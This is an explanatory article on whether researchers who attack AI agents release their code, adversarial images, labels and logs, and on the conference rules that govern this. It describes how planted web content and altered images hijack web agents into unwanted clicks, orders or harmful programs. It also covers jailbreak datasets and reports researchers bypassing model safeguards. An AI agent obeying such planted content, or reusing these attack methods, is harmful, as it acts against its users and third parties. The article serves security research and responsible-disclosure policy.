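# Releasing or withholding attack code and malicious examples in AI agent security research

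## What do researchers release when they publish an attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software to carry out a task for a user. It clicks in a browser, fills in forms, runs programs or calls other tools until the task is finished. Many agents work from screenshots. At each step, the agent's software captures the screen, numbers the buttons and links, and passes all this to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as a click on item 21. The software discards the reasoning, finds the element with that number and clicks it.

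Security researchers attack AI agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they publish the results. Other people often can't practically check an attack or test a defence against it using the paper alone, so many teams also publish attack artefacts, which are anything beyond the paper that helps to repeat the attack. These artefacts are dual-use, meaning that whoever downloads them can use them for protection or for harm.

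### How agents come under attack

Web agents constantly read pages that strangers wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, as defined in *MUZZLE*, a study of attacks on web agents, an adversary plants malicious instructions in web content that an agent is likely to read during its task, and those instructions override what the user wanted. Choi, in *Agent Data Injection*, described a close relative of this attack. A single fake review on a shopping page led three web agents, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among them, to click buttons that their users never meant them to click. One user request was only for a summary of the reviews, and it ended with an order for a product. (A jailbreak is a different thing: an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.)

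To make an adversarial image, an attacker alters an image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads the image in a way the attacker chose. The image needs no readable instruction. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) put such alterations into a desktop wallpaper and a picture in a social-media post. When an agent captured one of these "malicious image patches" in a screenshot, it ran a harmful program the researchers had picked in advance.

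Working out which pixels to change usually takes access to the model's parameters. An attack built with full access to the target's parameters or code is called a white-box attack. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and no one can take them back. Scientific American explained in its coverage of the wallpaper attack that this access makes agents built on open models the most vulnerable. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private, but an attacker can build an adversarial image on an open model and hope it also works on a closed one. Researchers call this transfer, and much of the argument about what to release depends on how often it happens.

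### The parts of a release

The attack code is the program that makes malicious examples. A company can run it against its own agent, or against a model that came out after the paper. The company can also rework the attack to get around a new defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it is the fair test if real attackers will study the defence too. An attacker can do all of this with the same files. Anyone who runs the code still needs computing power, though. Aichberger and colleagues needed between 600 and about 74,000 rounds of optimisation per patch on a machine with eight data-centre processors, depending on how many situations and models the patch had to cover.

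The environment consists of the simulated websites, accounts and tools in which the agent runs during a test. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used two web pages that the researchers controlled, one of them a local clone of a Chinese developer blog, and ran the agents in virtual machines that could be restored afterwards. An automatic check then inspected the machine for effects such as a missing folder or a stopped service. Another team could use the same environment to test a defence under the same conditions. Attackers could also rehearse in it, but they already have access to real web pages, so releasing the environment probably helps them less than releasing any other part.

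A person can use finished malicious examples without the hardware to generate them or much understanding of how they work. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released 47,524 of them in *PHANTOM*, each an image with a text prompt meant to jailbreak a vision-language model. They did so because many research groups lack the resources to generate attacks on that scale. They call the dataset dual-use and offer it both for testing guardrails and for fine-tuning models that generate attacks.

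A trained attack model is a second AI model that produces the malicious examples. In *AdvAgent*, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial, feedback, adjustment) to train one to write prompts that mislead web agents running on GPT-4. The training used only feedback from the agent under attack, so it did not require white-box access (access to the model's internals). Publishing the parameters of such a model spares others the training, which is the demanding part of the work. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) used the published parameters of AnyAttack, another team's attack model, without changing them. They could then turn each additional photograph into an adversarial image with almost no extra effort. Their purpose was to criticise exaggerated claims about such attacks, but someone planning a real attack would be spared the same work.

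Logs record what happened in each attempt. Liu and Lao published the stored verdicts of the AI model that graded their results, so anyone can recompute the paper's numbers in about 30 seconds on a laptop without paying for the grading model. These verdicts probably offer little to an attacker. Logs of an agent's behaviour are riskier to release. Those in AgentHijack include the model's reply, the command that the software extracted from it, the screenshots and the final state of the machine. A defender can use them to find and strengthen the point where most attacks failed, but an attacker can use the same information to improve the attack.

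### Why annotations matter

An annotation labels an example with its intended harm, the model it came from, and the models it worked against. Annotations take up little space next to thousands of images, and a team preparing a release could easily treat them as a minor detail.

A released dataset may include a column that records which image worked on which model. Someone building a detector can use this column as ground truth, because the detector has to learn to distinguish images that hijack a model from images that are merely noisy. Without the column, the two kinds are mixed together unlabeled. An attacker can use the same column to choose images that work on a particular model.

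VisInject gives an idea of how much searching a list of successful attacks can save. Liu and Lao showed clean and altered versions of photographs to four small open models and compared the 6,615 resulting pairs of answers. The alteration disturbed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 pairs showed anything resembling the content the attacker wanted, and only two contained the exact phrase. Somebody trying pairs at random would need about 130 attempts to find a trace of the intended content and over 3,000 to find the exact phrase. The published labels make that search unnecessary, and the release also includes a curated set of ten successes. This release is unlikely to do much harm, because Liu and Lao found that the attack mostly fails.

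When an attack is strong enough that nine images in ten work on the target model, an attacker can do without labels for that target. The useful labels are those that show which other models the images work on, because nobody can guess that reliably. In tests on models that match images with text, *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that success depended on the particular pair of source and target models. Good transfer from one model to another did not imply good transfer in the other direction. Transfer therefore has to be tested for each pair, and a label column contains the results.

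The same attack method can succeed far more often against one model than another. One method in PHANTOM drew harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 84.6% of attempts and from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.8%, as scored by an automated judge. Gallivanone and colleagues used this kind of information themselves. They first generated equal numbers of attacks on each source model, then concentrated on the sources whose attacks transferred best in early results. An attacker with limited resources would do the same. Both percentages come from a table in the paper. A team that prints such a table but withholds its label file has still published a coarse version of what the file contains.

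Labels also depend on what the researchers counted as success. AgentHijack measures whether the model wrote the attacker's command, whether the agent's software accepted it as an action, and whether the machine changed. Across 600 cases, the rates were 84.5%, 47.0% and 20.3%. For one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model wrote the command in all 120 of its cases, but the intended damage never occurred. A defender or attacker who received only the first measure would greatly overestimate how often the attack works on that agent.

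### WebMirage

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack called WebMirage. It is a useful example because the attack works very well on some models and rather poorly on others, and because the paper describes what the researchers released.

In the attack by Han and colleagues, the attacker controls one image on a web page, such as a product photo in an online shop, but cannot change the page's code, the user's request or the agent. The attacker wants the agent to click their product when it would otherwise have chosen another. This is difficult because the product's position, number and neighbouring products may change between visits, so an image that always pushes the model towards "item 3" will often lead to a click on the wrong product. Han and colleagues prepared their images to work despite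 such changes and accounted for how the agent's software turns the model's reply into a click. To do this, they used white-box access to both the model and the agent's code.

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, using four agent configurations and six open-weight models. Of these tasks, 1,710 ran on 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, and 540 ran in a sandbox shop. They kept only tasks that the agent completed properly without the attack, choosing an item other than the attack's target, so every success is a click that the image changed. They also counted a success only if the browser performed the click. WebMirage's average attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal, was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier method.

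That earlier method is Chameleon, from *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025). The gap of more than 70 points calls for some caution, because Chameleon was designed to send the agent to a web address and Han and colleagues had to adapt it to clicking on an item. They gave it a fixed item number as its goal, which is a handicap when the numbers change. The Chameleon paper had earlier reported near-zero success for previous methods once the surroundings of the image varied. In both papers, the new attack beats its predecessors under conditions that the new paper defines. The comparisons may be fair, but a reader can only find out by running both the old and new attacks, which requires the code to be available.

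Other results depend less on the comparison. With SeeAct, one of the agent frameworks in the study, the agent made the wrong selection in 90.0% of tasks on public websites and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. The most effective of three existing defences for agents reduced the attack's average success rate to 86.5%. The attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% of the time when it filled 10%. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. The 91.9% figure is a worst case for agents on open models of that generation and does not measure how a current commercial agent would behave.

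### Finished images and the code that makes them

Han and colleagues also took images built on one model, froze them, and tried them on others.

| Image built on | Image tried on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Related models* | | |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
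| LLaVA-v1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| *Different architectures* | | |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.5 | 4.5% |

The success rate stayed between 81.2% and 93.5% when the images were transferred between related models, but fell to between 4.5% and 23.8% across different architectures. Related models largely share the component that turns an image into numbers, which would explain the difference. The images also made the attacker's command more probable in every unrelated model, but usually not by enough to change the click.

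A finished WebMirage image threatens agents that run the source model or a close relative, but it is unreliable against others. An ordinary upgrade does not make the image harmless, as the step from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 shows, but switching to another model family mostly does. Both single images and collections of them therefore become less useful to attackers as operators switch families.

The code stays useful much longer than the images. Its holder can make new images for other open-weight models, including models that did not exist when the paper came out. This takes hardware and some skill in adapting the code to a new agent. Han and colleagues used four workstation graphics cards. The code is clearly more useful to a competent attacker, so a team that publishes it and withholds the images has withheld the less dangerous part. The images are more useful to an unskilled attacker, who may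 never get the code to run but can certainly upload a picture. The choice between releasing images and releasing code therefore depends partly on which kind of attacker the researchers worry about more.

Neither part gives an attacker a direct way to attack a closed model, so the attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from other models. The low figures in the lower half of the table may not be permanent. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on average 21.5 percentage points above the best earlier method. Those tests used 1,000 pairs of source and target images and did not require an agent to click on anything, so the result is not comparable with WebMirage's, but it does suggest that attacks are transferring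 better from open models to closed ones. In PHANTOM, jailbreaks made on open models worked on closed ones more than 20% of the time in most cases. The most effective jailbreaks embedded the harmful request in the image as text rather than altering pixels imperceptibly.

### The two appendices

Han and colleagues end with appendices on ethics and open science, both of which some security conferences require. In the ethics appendix, they explain how they tested on real websites without attacking them. The agent visited the real site, and a browser they controlled replaced one picture with an adversarial image on their own machine. The websites never received any malicious content, and no customer or merchant saw it.

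Han and colleagues also emailed the developers of SeeAct before publication to describe the weakness and suggest possible defences. The appendix does not mention notifying the developers of the other agents, the makers of the models or the 13 websites. Han and colleagues argue that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, because silence would leave agents open to attacks that nobody notices. They also say developers can use the released framework to test agents before deployment.

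The open-science appendix to Han and colleagues' paper links to a public repository and lists three items: the code that optimises the adversarial images, the preprocessing pipeline it needs, and the scripts that analyse how an agent's software turns a model's reply into an action. Together, these are the tools for making the adversarial images. The analysis scripts support an important step in the attack. When Han and colleagues left that step out, average success dropped from 91.9% to 70.4%, and the optimisation did not converge within its limit in any of the four configurations.

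The appendix does not list finished images, labels for them, the 2,250 tasks or any logs, though the repository may contain more than the appendix names. Han and colleagues do not explain the omissions. They may have been cautious, or concerned about copyright, since the adversarial images are altered versions of pictures from real websites, or they may have thought the three listed items were sufficient. If the list is complete, a defender who wants WebMirage images to train a detector would have to produce them, and a reviewer who wants to check the 91.9% figure would have to reconstruct the tasks from their description. The paper does report the success rate for each model.

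### Two other image attacks

Aichberger and colleagues, by contrast, released finished material. Their paper *MIP against Agent*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, comes with public code and data, and its appendix prints the two harmful programs that the patches trigger. In an impact statement, they advise people to avoid such agents for now or confine them to virtual machines without sensitive data.

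Aichberger and colleagues' patches transferred far worse than WebMirage's images. One patch, built for three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 at once, worked on those three nearly every time but failed in every trial on a fourth version from the same family. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found transfer rates above 80% between related models. The difference may be partly due to the attacks' goals, because a WebMirage image has to cause only one click, whereas a patch counts as successful only if the model reproduces an entire program exactly. Aichberger and colleagues are not very reassured by the poor transfer. They point out that if agents become as common as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines.

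AgentHijack has no figures on transfer between models, because Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the same model they then attacked. They did test moving the patch on the page. It produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts in its original position, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions. A patch like this is nearly useless without the page layout it was made for, so an attacker would need the environment, which is the most harmless part of other releases, to use the image. The paper describes the tasks, logs and label fields in some detail but has no link to code or data. Liu and colleagues left out the full attack commands "for brevity and safety".

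These three papers don't show teams being most careful with the images that work in the widest range of settings. The patches that failed on the one unfamiliar model came with code and data. The patches that stopped working when moved came with neither, so nobody outside the team can rerun the 600 cases and check the 20.3% figure.

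## What do conferences require authors to share, and when may they withhold?

Computer scientists publish much of their research at peer-reviewed conferences. Each year the organisers issue a call for papers with the rules for submissions, and they can reject a paper that breaks those rules before anyone has judged its science. The four leading computer security conferences are USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). USENIX Security required every paper for its 2026 meeting to include one appendix on ethics and one on open science, and Han and colleagues' WebMirage paper has both.

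In conference rules, an artefact is any code, dataset, model or script behind a paper, whether or not it relates to an attack. At USENIX Security and ACM CCS, authors share artefacts by default, and attack material is one of the exceptions.

### The rules at USENIX Security since 2025

USENIX introduced its open-science policy for the 2025 symposium. Authors had to share their artefacts unless they gave a detailed justification for withholding them, and the call for papers gave only one example of a good reason, a licensing restriction. The artefacts had to be available after acceptance, before the final version of the paper was due. Authors who ignored the policy risked rejection, and USENIX could bar those who promised artefacts but never delivered them from future submission cycles. USENIX also issued new ethics guidelines that year and required all authors to discuss the ethics of their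 work, even if they thought the subject did not apply to them.

For 2026, USENIX brought the deadline for artefacts forward to the day of submission so that reviewers could use them to judge the paper. Every paper needed "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science" appendices, each up to a page long. The call for papers allowed attack researchers to withhold an artefact to prevent misuse of an adversarial method before defences against it were in place. Its other example reasons for withholding were licensing restrictions and harm to study participants.

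USENIX's rules for 2027 apply to papers submitted since August 2026. They still require an Open Science appendix but only "strongly" encourage one on ethics. Reviewers continue to assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload artefacts. Accepted reasons for withholding an artefact from the public now include "adversarial risk", alongside licensing and harm to study subjects.

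In its 2027 rules, USENIX also says that a team with an artefact too risky to make public should still submit it for review if at all possible, and note in the appendix that it will not be released. The examples of artefacts that teams may withhold even from reviewers involve non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints. Under the 2026 wording, a team could cite the danger of misuse as a reason to withhold its attack code from reviewers too.

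Neither wording specifies how long an attack can stay private. The 2026 reason expires, in principle, once a defence is in use, but some attacks have no good defence. Existing defences barely weakened WebMirage, for example, and people who run an open-weight model may keep an old copy long after a safer one comes out. A team with such an attack could have claimed the 2026 exception for years. "Adversarial risk" has no time limit or threshold. All working attack code carries some adversarial risk, so reviewers have to decide how much justifies withholding it.

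### How a team withholds an attack artefact

USENIX described the procedure in most detail in its 2026 call for artefacts. Suppose a team has built an attack on web agents and wants to withhold the code that generates the malicious images. It must justify this in the Open Science appendix when it submits the paper. It can't wait until the paper is accepted to say that the code is too dangerous to release.

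The reviewers then assess the authors' justification for withholding code along with the paper. If they disagree with it, the authors must share the code or the conference will not publish the paper. USENIX lists interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) as examples of artefacts that authors may withhold for ethical reasons. Authors who are unsure can ask the chairs beforehand, but reviewers make the decision, and they may know less than the authors about how easily somebody could misuse the code.

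A good reason for withholding one part of a paper's materials does not justify withholding the rest. USENIX already had this rule for 2025, and gave the example of a company's confidential dataset, which authors may withhold but should still publish the source code. Under the USENIX rules, Liu and colleagues would have had to justify leaving the full attack commands out of their AgentHijack paper, and would probably have had to publish the rest, such as the scripts that check whether an attack damaged the machine. USENIX does not say whether images, labels or logs count as sensitive, so authors have to decide for each part.

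USENIX recommends restricting access to the sensitive parts. Authors store these files in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, where they can control who downloads them. They can keep two repositories, one restricted and one public. Authors lose their paper's acceptance if they restrict anything that is not sensitive, during or after the evaluation.

USENIX does not accept GitHub or personal websites for the final storage of artefacts, because authors can change or delete what they keep there. Permanent storage lets readers check a paper many years later, but it also makes it hard for authors to withdraw attack code they regret releasing. USENIX made acceptance in 2026 conditional on the artefacts staying public.

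After acceptance, the artefact evaluation committee compares the files online with those the authors submitted and promised. Authors in the first 2026 cycle had a week for this step, from notification on 4 December 2025 to the deadline on 11 December. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, a paper loses its acceptance if its artefacts are late or missing. Authors must also warn the committee about artefacts designed to do damage, so that members can take precautions before running them. Aichberger and colleagues' malicious image patches would presumably need such a warning.

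Authors can ask the committee to check whether the artefact works and whether it reproduces the paper's main results. At least two members examine each artefact, and they must treat it as confidential and keep no part of it afterwards. USENIX offers these checks even for artefacts that authors cannot make public. This weakens the argument that attack code must be released so that others can confirm the attack's success rate, since two independent people can confirm it with private access. But private checks don't give the code to other researchers who might later want to test a new defence against the attack.

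Confidential review also depends on the security of the submission software. In January 2026, ACM CCS reported that intruders had exploited a flaw in HotCRP, its submission system, and downloaded about 500 papers and attachments, but not the names of authors or reviewers. USENIX uses HotCRP too. Most artefacts under review are hosted elsewhere, at anonymous links. USENIX forbids tracking on those links so that authors cannot identify their reviewers, which also means a team would probably not notice if a link to its attack code leaked.

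A team that only needs time can ask for an embargo. Papers from the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027 normally appear after the final versions are due on 14 January 2027. An embargoed paper appears on 11 August, the first day of the symposium, which gives developers almost seven more months to prepare. Papers from the second cycle come out on that day anyway, so an embargo would not delay them. The team still submits an embargoed paper's artefacts to the committee for checking.

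### The ethics analysis and the Menlo Report

The ethics rules are broader and cover whether researchers should do the work and publish it at all. For 2026, USENIX asked authors for a stakeholder analysis unless they could justify another approach. They first had to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. For WebMirage, the list would include shoppers, merchants, agent developers and the makers of the underlying models.

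The authors then had to describe how the research, and later its publication, could affect each of these groups. USENIX asked them to consider both tangible harms, such as lost money, and violations of rights that cause no tangible harm. They also had to describe how they had reduced the harms and which harms remained. They had to explain why they had decided to do the research and, separately, why they had decided to publish it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, published in August 2025 to help with this work, lists the disclosure of tools, methods and vulnerabilities to malicious actors among the harms that research can cause.

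USENIX took its suggested principles from the Menlo Report, an ethical framework for research on information and communication technology. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues published at ACM CCS in November 2026, traces the report to a 2009 argument among network researchers about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate the botnets (networks of hijacked computers) they were studying. The report followed in 2012, but none of the four leading conferences mentioned it in a call for papers until IEEE S&P did in 2022. USENIX and NDSS had done so by 2025. Some of the study's interviewees thought the report was not very "actionable" and too tied to the problems of its time.

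The report's four principles are Respect for Persons, Beneficence, Justice, and Respect for Law and Public Interest. The first two can conflict when a team is deciding whether to release attack code. Under Beneficence, authors weigh the expected harms against the expected benefits, but under Respect for Persons they also try to avoid violating anyone's rights, and a large benefit to others may not make up for a violation. USENIX told authors whose analyses conflicted to explain which course they chose and why.

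It also encouraged them to state and defend their assumptions about how likely each outcome is. The case for releasing or withholding attack code depends largely on guesses about how many people would misuse it, how many of those could have built it themselves, and how many others would use it to build a defence. Readers can't check these guesses if authors write only that the benefits outweigh the risks.

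USENIX warned authors not to decide first and look for an ethical argument afterwards. Authors also couldn't rely on what similar papers had done, because new knowledge or technology might have changed the balance. Approval from a university's ethics board was not enough either, because USENIX did not expect such boards to understand security research well.

The guidelines for 2026 also state that sometimes the most ethical path is "not to publish the research after it is complete". The 2025 USENIX call for papers mentioned only dropping a project or changing how the team carried it out. It is difficult to tell whether anyone has followed the newer advice, because a team that does so publishes no paper and outsiders are unlikely to hear about the decision.

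For most attack research, it is more practical to publish the paper and withhold some of the artefacts. The ethics guidelines are less helpful with this choice because they treat publication as one decision. The Open Science appendix lists the artefacts individually, but authors need to justify only what they leave out. A team that publishes everything therefore never has to explain why its finished images or trained attack model should be public.

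Vulnerabilities come under a stricter rule. USENIX expected researchers to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to wait. It could reject a paper whose authors had neither reported the flaw before submission nor made a convincing case for the delay. The ethics appendix had to state whom the authors had told and what came of it. (Whether such a warning achieves much when a flaw has no patch is a separate problem.)

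On the whole, these rules make it riskier for authors to withhold too much than to release too much, so an author who is unsure about an artefact will probably find it easier to release it. A committee can easily see that a promised file is missing, and the paper then loses its place. Deciding whether a file is too dangerous to publish takes judgement, and a reviewer has to raise the issue first. At USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS, the reviewer can flag the paper for a research ethics committee. One or two members look into it and question the authors, the committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that reviewers who focus on the technical side overlook ethical problems, so that the committee never sees the paper.

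### The dispute over compulsory ethics sections

USENIX Security was the first of the four leading conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues studied what researchers thought of this and similar measures. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, the earliest from 1998, and interviewed 20 researchers. Ten were senior, many of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten were junior, mostly doctoral students.

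They also searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related vocabulary. In 2024, the last year before the requirement, it appeared in 22.3% of papers across the four conferences and in 28.3% of those at USENIX Security. Even at USENIX Security, most authors apparently did not discuss ethics unless they had to.

In the first 2025 cycle, more than 20% of submissions failed the requirement, mainly because they had no ethics section, according to Hantke and colleagues. This figure mostly reflects how authors read the call for papers, not how ethical their research was. The programme chairs counted 245 administrative rejections in the first cycle and 105 in the second, but these cover breaches of all the submission rules. Authors seem to have learned quickly to include the section, though they may not have thought any harder about what to put in it.

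Several interviewees doubted that requiring an ethics section had worked as intended. One senior researcher compared the requirement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. If conferences enforce the requirement too strictly, authors may do the minimum and have a language model write the section. Two junior researchers said they already copied text from other papers or used a language model for it. A former programme chair said of the requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of rejections over formalities. In 2026, USENIX could still reject a paper because its ethics appendix had the wrong title.

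One argument for requiring an ethics section is that a voluntary one would miss authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work. According to one interviewee, these authors write the papers with the worst ethical problems. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section helped them to reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. The requirement is also a small burden, since the section has its own page and a paper without ethical problems needs only a few sentences. Hantke and colleagues recommend an ethics section in every paper, with clearly defined exceptions for authors who have worked through a short list of questions and found nothing to discuss.

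By the time their study appeared, USENIX had instead made the appendix optional for 2027. It expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks. Releasing code that hijacks web agents could well pose such a risk, so a team with such code would be unwise to skip the appendix. USENIX can still ask for more information when the discussion of ethics is inadequate.

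The interviews don't show who is right. Hantke and colleagues point out that people who care about ethics were more likely to take part, and that 20 interviews do not show how common an opinion is. They also did not measure whether any team changed its plans because it had to write an ethics section. The main argument for requiring one seems weaker for attack research than for other work, because researchers who write attack papers already know that their work could do harm. The greater danger is that they will use a standard argument that would fit almost any attack paper, such as that secrecy leaves users exposed. An ethics section would be more useful if it had to cover the particular code, images and labels in the release.

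Compulsion has had a clearer effect on the sharing of artefacts. A public tally on the web page *USENIX Security* lists 142 papers with available artefacts in 2024 and 394 in 2025, the first year of the open-science policy. The number of papers whose artefacts the committee found to be functional also rose, from 126 to 204, and the number with reproduced results went from 99 to 150. As a share of the available artefacts, however, the functional ones fell from 89% to 52%. Part of the reason may be that authors have to pass the availability check but can skip the other two. The policy has put many more files online, and for about half of them nobody on the committee has confirmed that they work. (The number of accepted papers may also have changed between the two years, which would affect the totals.)

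### Rules at other conferences

ACM CCS adopted a similar open-science policy for 2026. Its *Call for Papers* asks authors to share their artefacts "whenever legally, ethically, and practically possible" and requires an Open Science appendix that justifies any omission. Acceptable reasons include concerns about responsible disclosure and the risk of releasing adversarial methods prematurely. The organisers encourage authors who cannot share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artefacts that still let reviewers assess the method. For example, researchers who develop an attack might replace the harmful goals in their dataset with harmless ones.

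Reviewers at ACM CCS may reject a paper if they cannot evaluate a central claim without an artefact and the authors have no convincing reason for withholding it. Reviewers who use or share a submitted artefact for anything other than review can lose their place on the committee and face bans. The conference requires an ethics appendix only for papers that raise ethical concerns, and refers authors to USENIX's 2026 policy for details. One of its examples is real-world vulnerability analysis, so most papers on attacks against deployed agents would need the appendix. The *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS, a sister conference, sets out much the same arrangement for 2027.

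IEEE S&P lets authors choose whether to share artefacts. For 2026, it strongly encouraged sharing but did not make acceptance depend on it, and the 2027 wording is the same. A team can therefore publish an attack there and withhold all of the code without having to persuade anyone that the code is dangerous. But if the team wants the artefact committee to check its results, it must intend to publish the artefacts eventually. The 2026 organisers allowed a delay for exploits under embargo but would not evaluate proprietary artefacts that were never going to be public. USENIX is stricter about sharing, but its committee will test artefacts that stay private.

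| Conference | Sharing artefacts | Reason for withholding attack material | Ethics appendix or section |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025 | Default, before the final paper is due | Any that reviewers accept | Compulsory |
| USENIX Security 2026 | Default, at submission | Misuse before defences are in place | Compulsory |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Default, within three days of submission | "Adversarial risk" | Strongly encouraged |
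| ACM CCS 2026 | Default, within three days of submission | Premature release of adversarial methods; responsible disclosure | Where concerns arise |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Voluntary | None needed | Not compulsory for all papers |

NDSS has a research ethics committee and refers authors to the Menlo Report. But when Hantke and colleagues surveyed the field, neither NDSS nor IEEE S&P required every paper to include an ethics section.

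Many attacks on AI agents are published at machine-learning conferences rather than security conferences. NeurIPS, where Aichberger and colleagues published their wallpaper attack, has authors fill in a checklist. One question in the 2025 checklist asked whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. This question is more relevant to attack artefacts than anything in the USENIX appendices, because it asks authors to defend what they release as well as what they withhold. Several researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues wanted security conferences to adopt a similar checklist, partly so that papers would not be rejected over formalities.

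Differences between the conferences give authors some choice over which rules to follow. One interviewee had seen one of the four leading security conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another later accept it. Half of the interviewees complained that individual conferences change their guidelines from year to year, so a team that resubmits a rejected paper may have to rewrite its appendices. Hantke and colleagues propose a joint body to set common standards for all four conferences.

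Even a joint body would have limited control over what becomes public. USENIX lets authors post a preprint or disclose a vulnerability while their paper is under review, and its rules don't prohibit them from posting the attack code the same day. If the reviewers later decide that the code should have stayed private, they can reject the paper, but people may already have downloaded the code.

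## What do authors release in practice, and how do they justify it?

The best count of what authors release comes from a neighbouring field, in which the AI agent carries out the attack itself. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers on agents built for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Such an agent looks for a way in, tries it, and uses the result to choose its next step. Anyone who obtains one can use it on a system whose owner never agreed to a test. Researchers who build these agents therefore face much the same decision about release as a team with code for hijacking web agents.

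### How Happe and Cito chose and coded the papers

Happe and Cito ran two searches for papers in June 2026. A search of the publication database Scopus produced 215 candidates, of which they kept 35. Scopus misses many preprints, so they also looked through papers that cite either of two early, much-cited papers. They found 186 more candidates this way and kept 19. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that takes offensive actions and report tests of it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, tools that only write exploits, and companies' threat reports.

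Happe and Cito derived eleven points from the Menlo Report and the conference rules for 2026. Happe coded each paper on these points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, coded the same papers as a check, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

The audit covers only what authors wrote down, so a team that warned a company privately but left this out of the paper is counted as not having warned it. Happe, Cito and their co-authors wrote five of the 54 papers, including one of the two that the citation search started from. Dividing 54 papers into groups also leaves few papers in each group.

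### What the papers release

Happe and Cito found public code for 21 of the 54 agents (39%). In another six papers (11%), the authors withheld the full code but printed the offensive prompts that steer the agent. In four (7%), they stated that they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. In the remaining 23 (43%), the largest group, they did not say whether the code was available.

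In 31 papers (57%), the authors recognised that somebody could misuse their agent, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only eight (15%). Happe and Cito counted three kinds of action as concrete: reporting a vulnerability or a way around a model's safeguards to the company responsible, withholding or restricting the release for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by AI models. Including general advice, such as hardening systems, raises the share to 33%.

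Happe and Cito also give a deliberately generous estimate, in which 70% of papers took countermeasures. It assumes that everyone who wrote nothing about code had withheld it out of caution, and counts this as a countermeasure. That is hard to believe for all 23 papers, since academics have many other reasons not to publish code, such as lack of time or embarrassment about its quality.

The authors took much more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one measure to contain the agent during testing, such as running it in a sandbox or having a person approve its commands. Anyone who gets the code can remove these measures. In nine papers, the authors deliberately got around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer how they did it.

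In 39 papers (72%), authors justified building their agents by saying that penetration testers are scarce or that more people should be able to test their security. They mentioned preparing defenders for attacks of this kind in only eight (15%). Authors listed attackers among the people affected by their work in 17 papers, and in just four they explicitly weighed harm against benefit and stated a decision to go ahead. In only two papers, they pointed out that better models would make their agent more dangerous. This is a serious omission when code is released, because a user can often swap in a newer model without changing the rest of the agent.

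### Are authors who release code more careful?

Happe and Cito then compared the 27 papers that came with code or offensive prompts to the other 27.

| | Code or prompts released (27 papers) | Neither released (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors recognise dual use | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Any countermeasure, including general advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

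If anything, the figures suggest that authors who publish attack tools think more about misuse than other authors do. The difference in advice to defenders is larger than the last row shows, because the row counts withholding as a countermeasure in the second group, and nobody in that group reported any other concrete countermeasure.

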